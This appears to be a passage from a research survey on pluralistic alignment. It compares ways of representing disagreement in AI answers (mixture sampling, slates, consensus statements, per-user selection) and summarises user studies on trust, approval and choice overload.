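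However, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, a maximal lottery gives that answer every time. If 0.2% of people then switch to the other answer, the lottery always gives that one instead. Under proportional sampling, the same switch would only move the first answer's share from 50.1% to 49.9%.

Proportional sampling is also harder to manipulate than a maximal lottery. Suppose the 45% of residents who want a ban pretend to like limited hours least. "Open" then beats "hours" by 65 to 35, while "hours" still beats "ban" by 55 to 45 and "ban" still beats "open" by 80 to 20. No answer beats both of the others, so the maximal lottery becomes 60% hours, 30% ban and 10% open. The ban's supporters have raised its chance from zero to 30% by giving false rankings. They would gain nothing under proportional sampling, because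 only first choices count and the ban already has a 45% chance.

Proportional sampling is fair in that it gives each resident's first choice the same chance of deciding an answer, but a fifth of the town then reads "open", which 80% of residents like less than either alternative. The maximal lottery is fair to majorities, but it never shows the answers that 65% of residents rank first.

Neither rule accounts for how strongly people hold their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) warns that a random dictatorship can satisfy a majority's weak preferences while doing disproportionate harm to a minority. Maximal lotteries can similarly favour a model that serves some groups of users very badly, as Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found when they used the method to choose between models in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*.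 Their "robust lotteries" instead maximise performance under the worst plausible change in the mix of people whose preferences the data represents.

Exact proportional sampling requires the shares of first choices, which cannot be calculated from pairwise comparisons. Kim and colleagues use the comparisons to work out which shares are possible. In the town, at most 45% of residents can rank "ban" first, because only 45% prefer it to "hours". By the same reasoning, the limits are 55% for "hours" and 20% for "open". If the developer samples answers in proportion to these limits, residents read "ban" 37.5% of the time, "hours" 45.8% and "open" 16.7%. Every answer then gets at least 83% of its true share, both in this town and in the two others that produce identical comparisons. Kim and colleagues also describe a setting that gradually shifts sampling from proportional shares towards the answer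 that wins every head-to-head contest.

### Verbalized sampling

Storing several policies takes a lot of memory, so a developer might want a single model to act as the mixture. One option is verbalized sampling, in which the model lists several answers with their probabilities and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues reported that this method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did.

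Much of the gain over direct prompting seems to come from asking for a list, and the probabilities may add little. Liu and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list all possible answers, using the same score for distinct, high-quality answers as in their routing tests. On open-ended questions with 50 answers each, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the plain list and 8.7% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model scored 10.0% and 9.2%, respectively. On questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country, the Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

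*PopGen* (2026), which generates varied behaviours for simulated partners, found that the gain in diversity carried over to this task. Spreading the requests over several turns made the answers better but more alike, because the earlier answers anchored the later ones. Using a stronger model there improved quality and slightly reduced diversity. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) lists only the approaches in the first call, then writes each full answer in a separate call. For the town, the first call might list a ban, limited hours and open roads, and three more calls would each develop one of them.

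According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the original paper tested the stated probabilities on closed sets, such as countries and programming languages, by comparing them with how often each answer appears in a body of text. That is a reasonable test of whether the model reproduces its training data, but it doesn't show that a model's 20% for "open" matches the share of residents who want open roads. A developer who has survey figures should use those for the draw and use the model only to write the text.

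### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Verbalized sampling leaves the draw to software, which matters because current models are poor at sampling. Jang and colleagues tested ten prompts on GPT-4o with simple target distributions. Eight asked for one sample per call, and some of these explained the model's bias or gave it a step-by-step sampling procedure. Their average errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. The other two asked the model to describe the distribution in one call, and both had an error of 0.03.

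Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. For some targets, the model favoured one option so heavily that recovering a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the maximum was 2. Forbidding the favourite answer only produced another favourite. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o picked 37 in 52% of calls.

The problem grows during the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the open OLMo 2 family, the average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In another model family, extra training on code, without instructions, did not increase the error.

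Newer models have similar biases. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gave models, including versions of Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, choices that they should have made at random. On a task where only the option letters differed, most models systematically favoured C. When one item was labelled "Recommended", every model overwhelmingly chose it.

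One prompting method, Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought*, does seem to help. It tells the model to write a random string and work out its choice from that string. For the town, the model could add up the numerical codes of the characters and divide by 20. A remainder of 0 to 8 would mean "ban", 9 to 15 "hours" and 16 to 19 "open". Sakana AI reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 come close to true random sampling this way. GPT-4o's failure with step-by-step procedures suggests that the method depends on the model's ability to write an unpredictable string and do the arithmetic. A developer who controls the software doesn't need this method, because the software can easily generate real random numbers.

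### Training one model to act as a mixture

Training can correct the probabilities themselves. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, start from the fact that no single sample from a distribution is right or wrong. Only the frequencies over many samples can be wrong. If every answer in a group got the same score for how well the group matched the target, a common training method would subtract the group's average and have no signal left. They therefore score each answer separately:

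score = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers in the group)

Suppose the town's model answers the question many times, and the other answers in the group are 60% "ban", 35% "hours" and 5% "open". A "ban" answer scores 2 × (0.45 − 0.60) = −0.30, an "hours" answer scores 0, and an "open" answer scores 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = +0.30. Training then makes "open" more common and "ban" less common. On average, each update moves the model towards the target.

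In one test, the prompt described a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. A small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% afterwards, which is still about eight times too high. The trained model's median error on unfamiliar kinds of distribution was 0.38. The best method without training removed only 19% of the model's overall error. The training was for short outcomes with a stated target, so it is unclear how well it would carry over to long answers on a contested question.

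Another option is to fine-tune a model on real human answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, four small models answered survey questions, and three of them initially gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough fine-tuning on survey responses, all four came close to the human rate.

Other methods let software steer the variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to respond differently to explicit markers in its input. A developer could draw the marker at random, which would keep the randomness outside the model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a trained model's layers to their state before fine-tuning. This recovered diversity in three model families with little loss of accuracy, and it also worked when combined with verbalized sampling.

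Some evidence suggests that separately trained viewpoints vary more than personas do. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared OpinionGPT, which has a separately fine-tuned module for each of several social groups, with one model told to adopt personas from the same groups. In a survey of 193 questions, the modules gave only one distinct response on an average of 2.5 questions across ten groups, compared with 9.8 for the personas.

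### How a learned mixture collapses

A model that has learned the right proportions can still lose them in later training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that contains several fixed policies and can adjust their weights to earn more reward. The paper proves that the weight of every policy with less than the highest average reward falls to zero. If several policies tie for the highest reward, those that started with larger weights grow relative to the others.

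If the town's developer trains such a model further, using residents' average points as the reward, the model eventually recommends limited hours to everybody, because that option has the highest average (2.35). The 45% and 20% who want something else influence the recommendation only through the average.

Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated the effect in one small model with two policies, "Alice" and "Bob". Alice answered multiple-choice questions marked A and refused those marked B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the mark. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered as each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions marked A. They never rewarded the name "Alice", but the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked A and fell from 40% to zero on questions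 marked B.

The researchers built this model to make the effect easy to see, and ordinary models don't divide so neatly into separate policies. Still, a developer who trains a mixture first and improves the model later could run into the same problem. *PRISM* (2026), a training method unrelated to the PRISM dataset of ratings, is designed to keep several kinds of correct answer available during reinforcement learning. In tests on mathematics and code, it preserved diversity that was lost when training began from a standard starting point.

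A model can also lose its mixture without further training if it runs at a temperature of zero. It then always picks the most likely next piece of text, so a policy with even slightly more weight than the others determines every answer. If the policies are separate and ordinary software draws one using the mixture weights, neither further training nor a temperature of zero affects the draw. The policies could still become alike if the developer trained them all on one reward model.

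### The costs of randomness

Two neighbours who ask the same question will often get different recommendations, and each may assume that the assistant has a settled view. A journalist or regulator can also learn very little about the system from a single reply. To estimate the share of "open" answers to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, they would need about 250 separate draws. A short note explaining that the assistant picks one of several reasonable answers at random would prevent some of the confusion.

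*Luck in important decisions.* Sampling removes the uniformity in medical advice that worried Chandak and colleagues, but it also lets a random number help decide a patient's treatment. If 60% of physicians would operate and 40% would wait, the model would tell about 40 of every 100 identical patients to wait. Patients may have good reasons to choose differently, but the draw doesn't depend on those reasons. Although the variety benefits the population, each patient gets only one answer and bears its consequences.

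Giving a policy with dangerous answers a low weight limits how many people get those answers, but some still will. A policy with a weight of 2% answers about 2,000 of every 100,000 requests. Removing outliers doesn't exclude harmful views that are common, so the developer has to decide which answers are acceptable before sampling.

When a question has one correct answer, a mixture's accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies, so it can't exceed the best member's. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) measured this in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, using two sets of mathematics problems with images. They trained five policies from the same model, changing only the random seed, and drew one policy for each response.

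| | Geometry3K | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the five policies | 36.8% | 62.8% |
| Best single policy | 37.6% | 63.2% |

The researchers chose the best policy using the test results, which slightly favours that policy. On the geometry problems, they also compared the mixture with a policy chosen in advance on separate problems and found no detectable difference.

These five policies were nearly alike, but drawing at random is also a poor choice when policies differ in skill. With longer training on different data, one policy reached 45.2% on Geometry3K and 64.4% on MathVista, and another reached 38.8% and 67.8%. An equal draw between them would average 42.0% and 66.1%, below the better policy on each set. To benefit from the differences, a system has to send each problem to the policy that is better at it. Simple attempts to do this brought gains only when a problem counted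 as solved if the policy got it right at least 70% of the time, and those gains were small and uncertain.

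## How people respond to several answers

The points used for the town so far measure only which recommendation each resident gets, not whether people approve of a reply that also argues for the other side or trust an assistant whose answers conflict. User experiments have tested some of this, mostly for slates.

### Approval of replies that give both sides

The main evidence on approval comes from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, which surveyed 7,434 Americans on 20 issues that divide the country, such as abortion and gun control. For each issue, the researchers took ten questions from Reddit, some neutral and some politically charged, and collected eight replies to each. Five were ordinary replies from five different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one from each side's perspective, and a balanced one. The balanced reply is a two-item slate, with a short paragraph for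 each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs.

Each participant stated a position on four issues, read one reply on each, and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". Nobody knew which model had written the reply. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

| Reply | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
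|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Readers on both sides scored the balanced reply only about 8% lower than a reply that argued their own side. The balanced reply scored 0.08 higher than GPT-5.4's ordinary reply among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals.

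The researchers define a politically neutral reply as the one with "maximum equal approval". They discard any reply if there is another that one side likes more and the other side likes no less. From the rest, they pick the reply with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. This balanced reply won on 60% of the issues, and no other type won on more than 15%. They compared it with only seven others, though, so better replies may exist.

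People objected much more strongly on some issues. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced reply on abortion than for a reply on their own side. Liberals' approval was 14% lower on whether to move police funding to social services. The researchers conclude that these readers disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". People complained of false balance and poor clarity more often with balanced replies than with ordinary ones. Still, only 4% of responses to balanced replies expressed strong dislike, compared with 7% for ordinary replies and 14% for one-sided ones.

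High approval doesn't show that a reply is fair or complete. On average, people rated a reply that argued only their own side about as fair as a balanced one. Their ratings of bias, fairness and whether the reply included their own view also correlated with their approval. Users may fail to notice what is missing from a reply they like. The same tendency could affect the representation ratings in OvertonBench.

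The study also divided each issue into two sides. In the town, a reply with one paragraph for the ban and one for open roads would leave out limited hours, the first choice of 35% of residents. A third paragraph could cover that option, but it would lengthen the reply, and the researchers point out that adding one group's view can lower another group's approval.

### Trust when answers conflict

A balanced reply describes disagreement among the public. If an assistant instead shows several separate, conflicting answers, users may conclude that it doesn't know the answer.

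Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested a simple slate made of repeated samples from one model. Nineteen people, nearly all graduate students, each considered one of four questions. Each participant saw a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers side by side, and ten answers with colours marking similar sentences, in an order that varied between participants. The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, mental workload or how human the model seemed, but a study of 19 people could easily have missed a moderate effect.

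In interviews, several participants treated agreement between the answers as confirmation. One said that getting the same response ten times made the model seem very confident and its source reliable. When the answers to a logic puzzle conflicted, another concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". The four people who asked for advice on work-life balance were more open to variety, although one complained that the advice was inconsistent. Another trusted a set of answers more because it always contained something to approve of. That is a doubtful reason for trust, since a user could read a slate only to find support for an existing opinion.

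Treating agreement among answers as confirmation is risky when they all come from one policy. For example, ten samples from the policy trained with β = 0.1 on the choice between limited hours and a ban would include about nine recommendations of limited hours. A resident might take this as strong evidence for limited hours, although the town is split 55 to 45. If the samples come from one model, the assistant should say so.

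*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 252 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable, by about 0.16 standard deviations after adjustment for other differences. The effect was small, but it appeared even though the researchers had explained why there was more than one passage.

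For a factual question, some loss of trust is reasonable because at least one of the conflicting passages must be wrong. In the town, "ban" and "open" can both be reasonable answers, and a resident who trusts the assistant less for showing both has misunderstood the slate. The assistant could reduce this risk by saying that the answers differ because residents want different things. No one in the experiment received such an explanation, so it is unclear how well it would work.

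### What people learn from conflicting answers

Lee and colleagues also asked three comprehension questions. Average scores were similar for people who read conflicting passages and people who read consistent ones. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many passages were correct and whether the first one was, reading conflicting passages raised comprehension by about 0.13 standard deviations. Several participants said the differences between passages made them stop and think.

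The benefit was clear with two passages but not with three. When the researchers resampled their data to simulate models of different accuracy, two passages improved comprehension at every level of accuracy compared with a single passage, while three reduced it at nearly every level. This is a reason to be cautious about long slates, but it doesn't show that two answers are always best, because the passages ran to as many as 180 words each and a slate for the town could give each answer in two sentences.

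People were also less likely to get the main answer right when an incorrect passage came first. This supports randomising the order of a slate.

People were more likely to keep their own answer when the AI's passages conflicted, but they were no better at judging when to keep it. Everyone had guessed before reading. Among those whose guess differed from the AI's answer, 54 of 57 switched to it when they saw a single passage or several that agreed. When three passages conflicted, only 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer. In that group, 71% of those who had guessed wrongly switched to a correct majority answer, and 69% of those who had guessed correctly switched to an incorrect one.

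Some participants who saw three passages judged the answers by counting how many passages gave each one. One felt confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three". A slate with two versions of the ban and one of limited hours could mislead residents in the same way, so merging duplicates matters more. Stating the real level of support for each answer would also give readers a better basis for judgment than how often it appears.

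### Changing people's minds

A slate might also lead people to reconsider their position. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Each of the 83 students in the study spent five to ten rounds discussing with one chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The balanced chatbot gave one argument for the student's view and one against it in every round, like a two-item slate. The reinforcing chatbot always agreed, much like per-user selection that matches people to their existing opinion. The opposing chatbot always disagreed, as a badly matched per-user policy might.

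| Chatbot | Students who changed position | Average trust (1 to 7) | Later replies to a person that expressed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 31% | 5.49 | 39% |
| Opposing | 59% | 4.56 | 31% |
| Reinforcing | 33% | 5.17 | 49% |

The opposing chatbot changed significantly more minds than the balanced one, but students trusted it least. The opposing and reinforcing chatbots did not differ significantly in how many minds they changed.

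The figure for the balanced chatbot is hard to interpret because the study had no group without a chatbot. A third of the students changed position after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said, so many of the changes may have been ordinary wavering. Any move counted, including one from "agree" to "not sure". The study also didn't measure whether students could describe more viewpoints afterwards, which people can learn to do without changing their position. For example, a resident who reads a slate and still wants a ban may have learned a lot about the case for open roads.

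Afterwards, each student discussed the same question with a research assistant who followed a script and disagreed at first. Students who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement more often than those who had used the opposing one. The balanced group fell between them and did not differ significantly from either. A chatbot's effects may therefore carry over into conversations with people, at least for a few minutes.

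The opposing chatbot always had to disagree, so it switched sides whenever a student agreed with it, and some students found this unreliable. Song and colleagues suggest using several chatbots instead, each with a fixed viewpoint. Policies A, B and C could play this role in the town, since each would keep its position whatever the resident said. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to more contentious topics tied to politics, religion or identity. Their topic was abstract, and probably few students had strong feelings about it.

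### The effort of comparing answers

Reading several answers takes more work than reading one, and layout can make the work easier. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of showing many answers to 24 graduate students. One was an ordinary list in which users could collapse groups of answers. The other offered a grid and several kinds of highlighting, including one that gave the same colour to similar sentences in similar positions. The study had no single-answer condition, so it didn't test whether to show a large slate at all.

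In the first task, students chose among nine rewritten versions of an email and edited their favourite. The grid and the list led to equally good results in about the same time, and neither was clearly more popular. Some students liked the grid because they could glance between versions, whereas scrolling down the list to the ninth email meant losing sight of the first. Others found seeing nine emails at once overwhelming and preferred the list.

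In the second task, students looked for differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They found more differences with the grid and highlighting, and most said these features made the task easier. They also worked longer with them, 9.7 minutes on average compared with 8.8, which may explain part of the gain.

A slate of three short answers is much closer to the first task, so the town's developer probably doesn't need highlighting. It would still make sense to show the answers side by side where the screen allows it, with an option to collapse them. Colouring similar sentences could mislead readers, because "a ban would help the shops" and "a ban would hurt the shops" use nearly the same words but support opposite conclusions.

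Gero and colleagues also ran eight case studies in which people used the system for their own work, such as fiction, law and journalism. Several were reluctant to look at many answers until they tried it. One then decided that more answers were better because they offered more to choose from, and another found that a prompt failed once in 50 attempts. A resident with a passing question about the town centre may have less patience than these people, who had a professional reason to read closely.

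### How many options are too many

Consumer researchers call it "choice overload" when extra options make people less satisfied or less likely to choose anything. Earlier studies often found it with 24 or 30 options. *Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it also occurs with chatbot recommendations. American participants imagined asking ChatGPT for popular songs or places to visit in Kyoto, saw a list of a certain length and rated it from 1 to 7.

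| List from ChatGPT | Number of options | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Songs, satisfaction | 3, 10, 20, 30 | 4.32, 4.45, 4.76, 4.86 |
| Songs, satisfaction | 3, 30, 60 | 4.74, 4.97, 5.17 |
| Kyoto, intention to visit | 3, 20, 70 | 4.84, 5.05, 5.28 |
| Kyoto, satisfaction | 10, 60 | 5.00, 4.96 |

Longer lists did slightly better in the first three comparisons and no worse in the last. People seem to accept a long list more readily from a chatbot than from other sources. When the Kyoto list supposedly came from a friend, intention to visit fell from 5.80 with 20 places to 5.24 with 70. When it supposedly came from an online travel agency, satisfaction fell from 5.13 with 10 places to 4.04 with 60.

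The effects are small, and participants only rated the lists, without having to pick anything from them. Their ratings were also not entirely consistent. They were most satisfied with the list of 60 songs, but gave it a 5.41 on a scale where 4 meant the best number of options and 7 meant too many. In the first song study, the list of ten came closest to the ideal, at 4.25, and the list of three seemed too short, at 2.88.

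*The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* reports a different pattern in real purchases, based on a field experiment with 1.6 million customers of an online retailer. As the number of recommended products grew, customers at first became more likely to buy one and then less likely. This is stronger evidence about choosing, because the experiment measured what people did. But it tested personalised product recommendations, not answers people had requested from a chatbot. The two sets of results can both be true, since people may like the look of a long list and still find it harder to choose from.

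People can also be bothered when ChatGPT shortens its own list. *ChatGPT for Trip Planning* (2025) used five experiments to study the negative effect of having ChatGPT narrow down its recommendations. According to a summary from Hong Kong Polytechnic University (2026), the researchers reasoned that people worry about losing the best option, especially when the first list was long. They expected this to be less of a problem when people narrow the list themselves, and they concluded that people and ChatGPT should share the decision. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that users don't mind long lists from ChatGPT.

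For a slate, this suggests that residents should be able to dismiss answers themselves, instead of watching the assistant remove them. The comparison with songs is limited, though, because answers take longer to read than song titles. Someone who skips half the songs also loses little, while a resident who skips one of three answers about the town centre misses a whole viewpoint.

### Choosing among the outputs of several policies

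Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of a slate from several policies in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*. They built three systems, none of them a chatbot, that explain large sums of money. A rule-based policy divides the sum by the population, so $330 billion becomes about $1,000 per person in the United States. A second policy compares the sum to familiar objects suggested by online workers, such as a private jet. A third looks for a comparison that suits the topic. In an article about baseball salaries, for example, it might express the sum as a share of all players' pay.

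Sixty-two people acted as news editors. For each of 17 sentences, they saw one suggestion from each of three policies and could add one or none. They added one 65% of the time, choosing the rule-based suggestion in 24% of cases, the topic-based one in 24%, and the online workers' object in 17%. Preferences varied from person to person and from sentence to sentence. Editors used the rule-based suggestion more often as the sums grew, but their use of the other two didn't depend on the size of the sum.

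The researchers conclude that the combination clearly beats any single policy, but the experiment probably overstates the advantage because all the figures come from a screen that showed three suggestions together. An editor who picked the topic-based comparison might have accepted the rule-based one if it had been the only suggestion. If people judge a suggestion the same way when it is shown alone, editors would have used the rule-based policy between 24% and 65% of the time. Settling the question would require another group that saw only one suggestion per sentence.

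The editors' mixed preferences are better evidence for a slate than the size of the gain is. No policy suited every editor or every sentence, and the editors could see at once which suggestion they wanted. But choosing a comparison for a news article is a matter of taste, and the editors had no stake in the result. A resident choosing between a ban and open roads has more to consider and may need to read more than one line from each policy.

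### Selection, consensus and mixture sampling

None of these experiments tested per-user selection between policies that recommend different things, but the approval scores on political issues allow a rough estimate of how well it would work. A reply on the reader's side scored about 0.75, a reply on the other side just under 0.5, and the balanced reply nearly 0.7. An assistant that always picked the reader's side would therefore beat the balanced reply by about 0.06. If it picked the wrong side for more than 22% of readers, the balanced reply would do better. If it picked wrong for 30% of readers, the rate used earlier for the town, it would average about 0.66.

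Guessing a reader's view on an issue from their general politics would probably cause many errors. In the same study, participants often mixed liberal and conservative positions, and views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main political divide. Asking readers about the issue itself would work better. Approval might also rise if people knew they had chosen the viewpoint, since participants in the study received theirs at random.

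Consensus statements have a longer record of user tests, but mainly among people who helped to produce them. This was true of the Habermas Machine groups and of the people who reported satisfaction with pluralistic agents in the budget study by Anthis and colleagues. An assistant's user usually just reads the finished text, and these studies didn't compare how such readers respond to a consensus statement and to a slate.

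Mixture sampling has the least supporting evidence. No experiment described so far gave people one answer drawn from a weighted set of policies and measured how they felt about it. Swoopes and colleagues used random samples, but they showed ten at a time and drew them all from one model.

As a rough estimate from the political scores, readers who received one of the two one-sided replies by coin toss would rate it about 0.61 on average, compared with nearly 0.7 for the balanced reply. In the experiment on Nobel laureates, people in the single-passage group received a correct or an incorrect passage at random, which is close to what happens in mixture sampling. Of the 15 whose first guess differed from their passage, 14 adopted its answer. People may accept whichever answer they receive on a subject they know little about, but they would probably resist more on a question like the ban, where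 many already have a view.

The loss of trust that Lee and colleagues measured may also indicate what happens when two neighbours compare their answers. But their participants saw the conflict immediately, while most users of an assistant that samples its answers would never learn of it. Researchers could test this directly by giving each person one sampled answer, telling only half of them that it was sampled, and later showing everyone what the other policies had recommended. They would measure trust before and after that last step, because a method that people accept only while they don't know about it would be hard to defend.

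## Deciding which form an answer should take

A system has to work out what kind of question it has received before it can choose the form of its answer. A slate suits the question about the town's cars but not an arithmetic problem, and a random draw that works well for a story could hurt a patient.

### Sorting the question

A developer can have the system check four things, in this order:

1. How much harm could a bad answer do? If it could injure someone or cost them a lot of money, every answer needs stricter checks, and a random draw shouldn't decide which one the user gets.
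2. Is there one correct answer? If so, the system gives it, even to a user who would prefer a different one.
3. Has the user asked for a particular viewpoint or style? If so, the system picks the policy that fits.
4. Why would people choose different answers? If they disagree about values or uncertain evidence, the question is contested and the system shows several answers. If they just have different tastes, it can draw one at random.

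The model checks whether a question has a correct answer before following the user's request, so that nobody can get a falsehood by stating a preference for it. A consensus statement is mainly useful when a group has to settle on one course of action, as the town council does. A slate is better for a resident who only wants to understand the dispute.

Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as correct if it is proven or if people overwhelmingly agree on it. When the two conflict, proof should take priority. Otherwise, a model could treat an established fact as contested because a poll showed disagreement.

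The system also has to sort requests by what the user is asking for rather than by topic. A filter that reacted to the word "abortion" would treat three different requests alike: a question with a correct answer ("Until what week is abortion legal in Italy?"), a question without one ("Should abortion be legal?"), and a student's request for a speech against abortion for a school debate, which calls for one viewpoint.

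Some questions will end up in the wrong category. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 questions are contested, and a classifier recognises 90% of them but also flags 2% of the others. It sends 180 contested questions and 196 ordinary ones to the slate, so more than half of the slates are unnecessary. Merging duplicates makes this less of a problem, because if every policy answers "408", the user sees "408" once. The 20 contested questions that the classifier misses are a worse problem, since those users get one answer and no sign that there are others.

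### Four prompts

Halpern and colleagues recommend slates for open-ended advice and policy deliberation, per-user selection for personal assistants, and mixture sampling for creative work. They think a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues, or a refusal when necessary. The table applies the four checks to different kinds of prompts.

| Prompt | One correct answer? | Why answers differ | Harm from a bad answer | Suitable reply |
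|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 24? | Yes | Mistakes | Usually low | One answer |
| Should I have knee surgery or try physiotherapy first? | Depends on the case | Evidence and attitudes to risk | High | Options that have passed a safety check, with questions about the case |
| Should abortion be legal? | No | Values | Mostly indirect | The main positions, with no recommendation |
| Write the first line of a story about a lighthouse. | No | Taste | Low | One random draw, or several short openings |

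None of the recommended uses covers the sum, which only needs the right answer from a calculator or the most accurate policy. Variety can still help with the explanation. Sorensen and colleagues mention mathematical proofs as a case where a model might show several approaches. A pupil could see 17 × 24 worked out as 340 + 68 and as 240 + 168, both of which give 408.

*The medical choice* calls for open-ended advice, so the system should offer a slate. Just listing the two treatments doesn't help much, because the better choice depends on the injury, the patient's age and what the patient needs the knee for. The system should ask about these and explain when each option makes sense. If the patient mentions a fever and a hot, swollen knee, which can be signs of an infected joint, the one correct answer is to get medical help immediately.

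Per-user selection, which is recommended for personal assistants, could do harm here. An assistant that knows its user is afraid of surgery might pick a policy that favours physiotherapy, and the user would never read the case for an operation. A declared preference can reasonably affect which treatment the assistant discusses first, but it shouldn't remove information about risks.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) told its models to inform users about medical, legal and financial matters without giving definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. In one example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. The approved reply gives the typical explanation, a drop in blood pressure, then lists common causes and describes when to see a doctor. The rejected reply is a one-line diagnosis.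 In another example, a user asks whether to buy a certain share, and the approved reply offers to set out the case for and against, which is a two-item slate.

The same version required models to apply the same reasoning and standards in similar situations. In its example, two students with different names hand in identical proofs and must get the same mark. Mixture sampling could break this rule even without any prejudice about names, because it might draw a strict policy for one student and a lenient one for the other. Sorensen and colleagues also consider randomness undesirable where a developer needs tight control over a model's behaviour.

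Halpern and colleagues explain that they don't want a model to express its own opinion or mirror the population on issues like abortion. That rules out mixture sampling, which would tell some users that abortion should be legal and others that it shouldn't. A slate is still acceptable, since a reply that describes the main positions and recommends none of them is also neutral.

They also see problems with their own suggestion. Too many refusals make a system less useful to people who need a thoughtful answer, and a reply that sounds neutral can still be biased in its framing. For many readers, the choice between "fetus" and "unborn child" already favours one side. Even a carefully balanced reply won't please everyone, as conservative readers' ratings on abortion showed.

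Halpern and colleagues recommend slates for policy deliberation and neutral answers for highly contested issues, but many policy questions are highly contested, and they give no test for telling the two cases apart. One solution is to use a slate for both and vary how it presents the answers. On the town's cars, each policy can recommend its own option. On abortion, the system can describe each position as the view of the people who hold it, without recommending any.

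A user can still ask for one perspective, such as a Catholic or a libertarian view of abortion. Sorensen and colleagues point out that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer, while members of a population may disagree. A request for "what Catholics think" may therefore need its own small slate of answers.

Mixture sampling works well for a story opening because getting one the user dislikes does no harm, and a class of 30 pupils won't all hand in the same first line. But a single writer who wants ideas would learn more from a slate of four openings, which takes only a few seconds to read. For short creative texts, the choice depends on whether the aim is variety for one user or variety among many. A writer halfway through a novel needs neither, because the next chapter has to match the earlier ones, and per-user selection can keep the style consistent.

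### What each form costs

Suppose a developer has an ensemble of four policies that each write 150-word answers. For the consensus statement, the system writes 16 drafts and holds no second round.

| Form | Texts generated per request | Words the user reads | Stored in addition to the policies | Answers to check before display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate | 4 | 600 | Software for merging duplicates | 4 |
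| Consensus statement | 20 | 150 | Four reward models and a drafting model | 1, or 5 if the system also checks the policies' answers |
| Per-user selection | 1 | 150 | Each user's choice | 1 |
| Mixture sampling | 1 | 150 | Four weights | 1 |

The consensus statement takes by far the most computation, because its four reward models have to give 64 ratings, one each for all 16 drafts. It also adds a delay, since drafting can't begin until the policies have answered. The slate's four answers can be written at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest. The slate's main drawback is the reading time. At 240 words a minute, its 600 words take two and a half minutes to read, compared with under 40 seconds for one answer.

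The system writes far fewer extra answers if it uses slates only where they help. With the classifier described earlier, 376 of every 10,000 questions get a slate, so the system writes 11,128 answers instead of 10,000, about 11% more.

The four policies also take up storage. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so four separate models take up about 64 gigabytes. The developer can save most of that space by training four adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify one shared model. Each policy added to the ensemble also needs its own reward model, training and safety tests before release.

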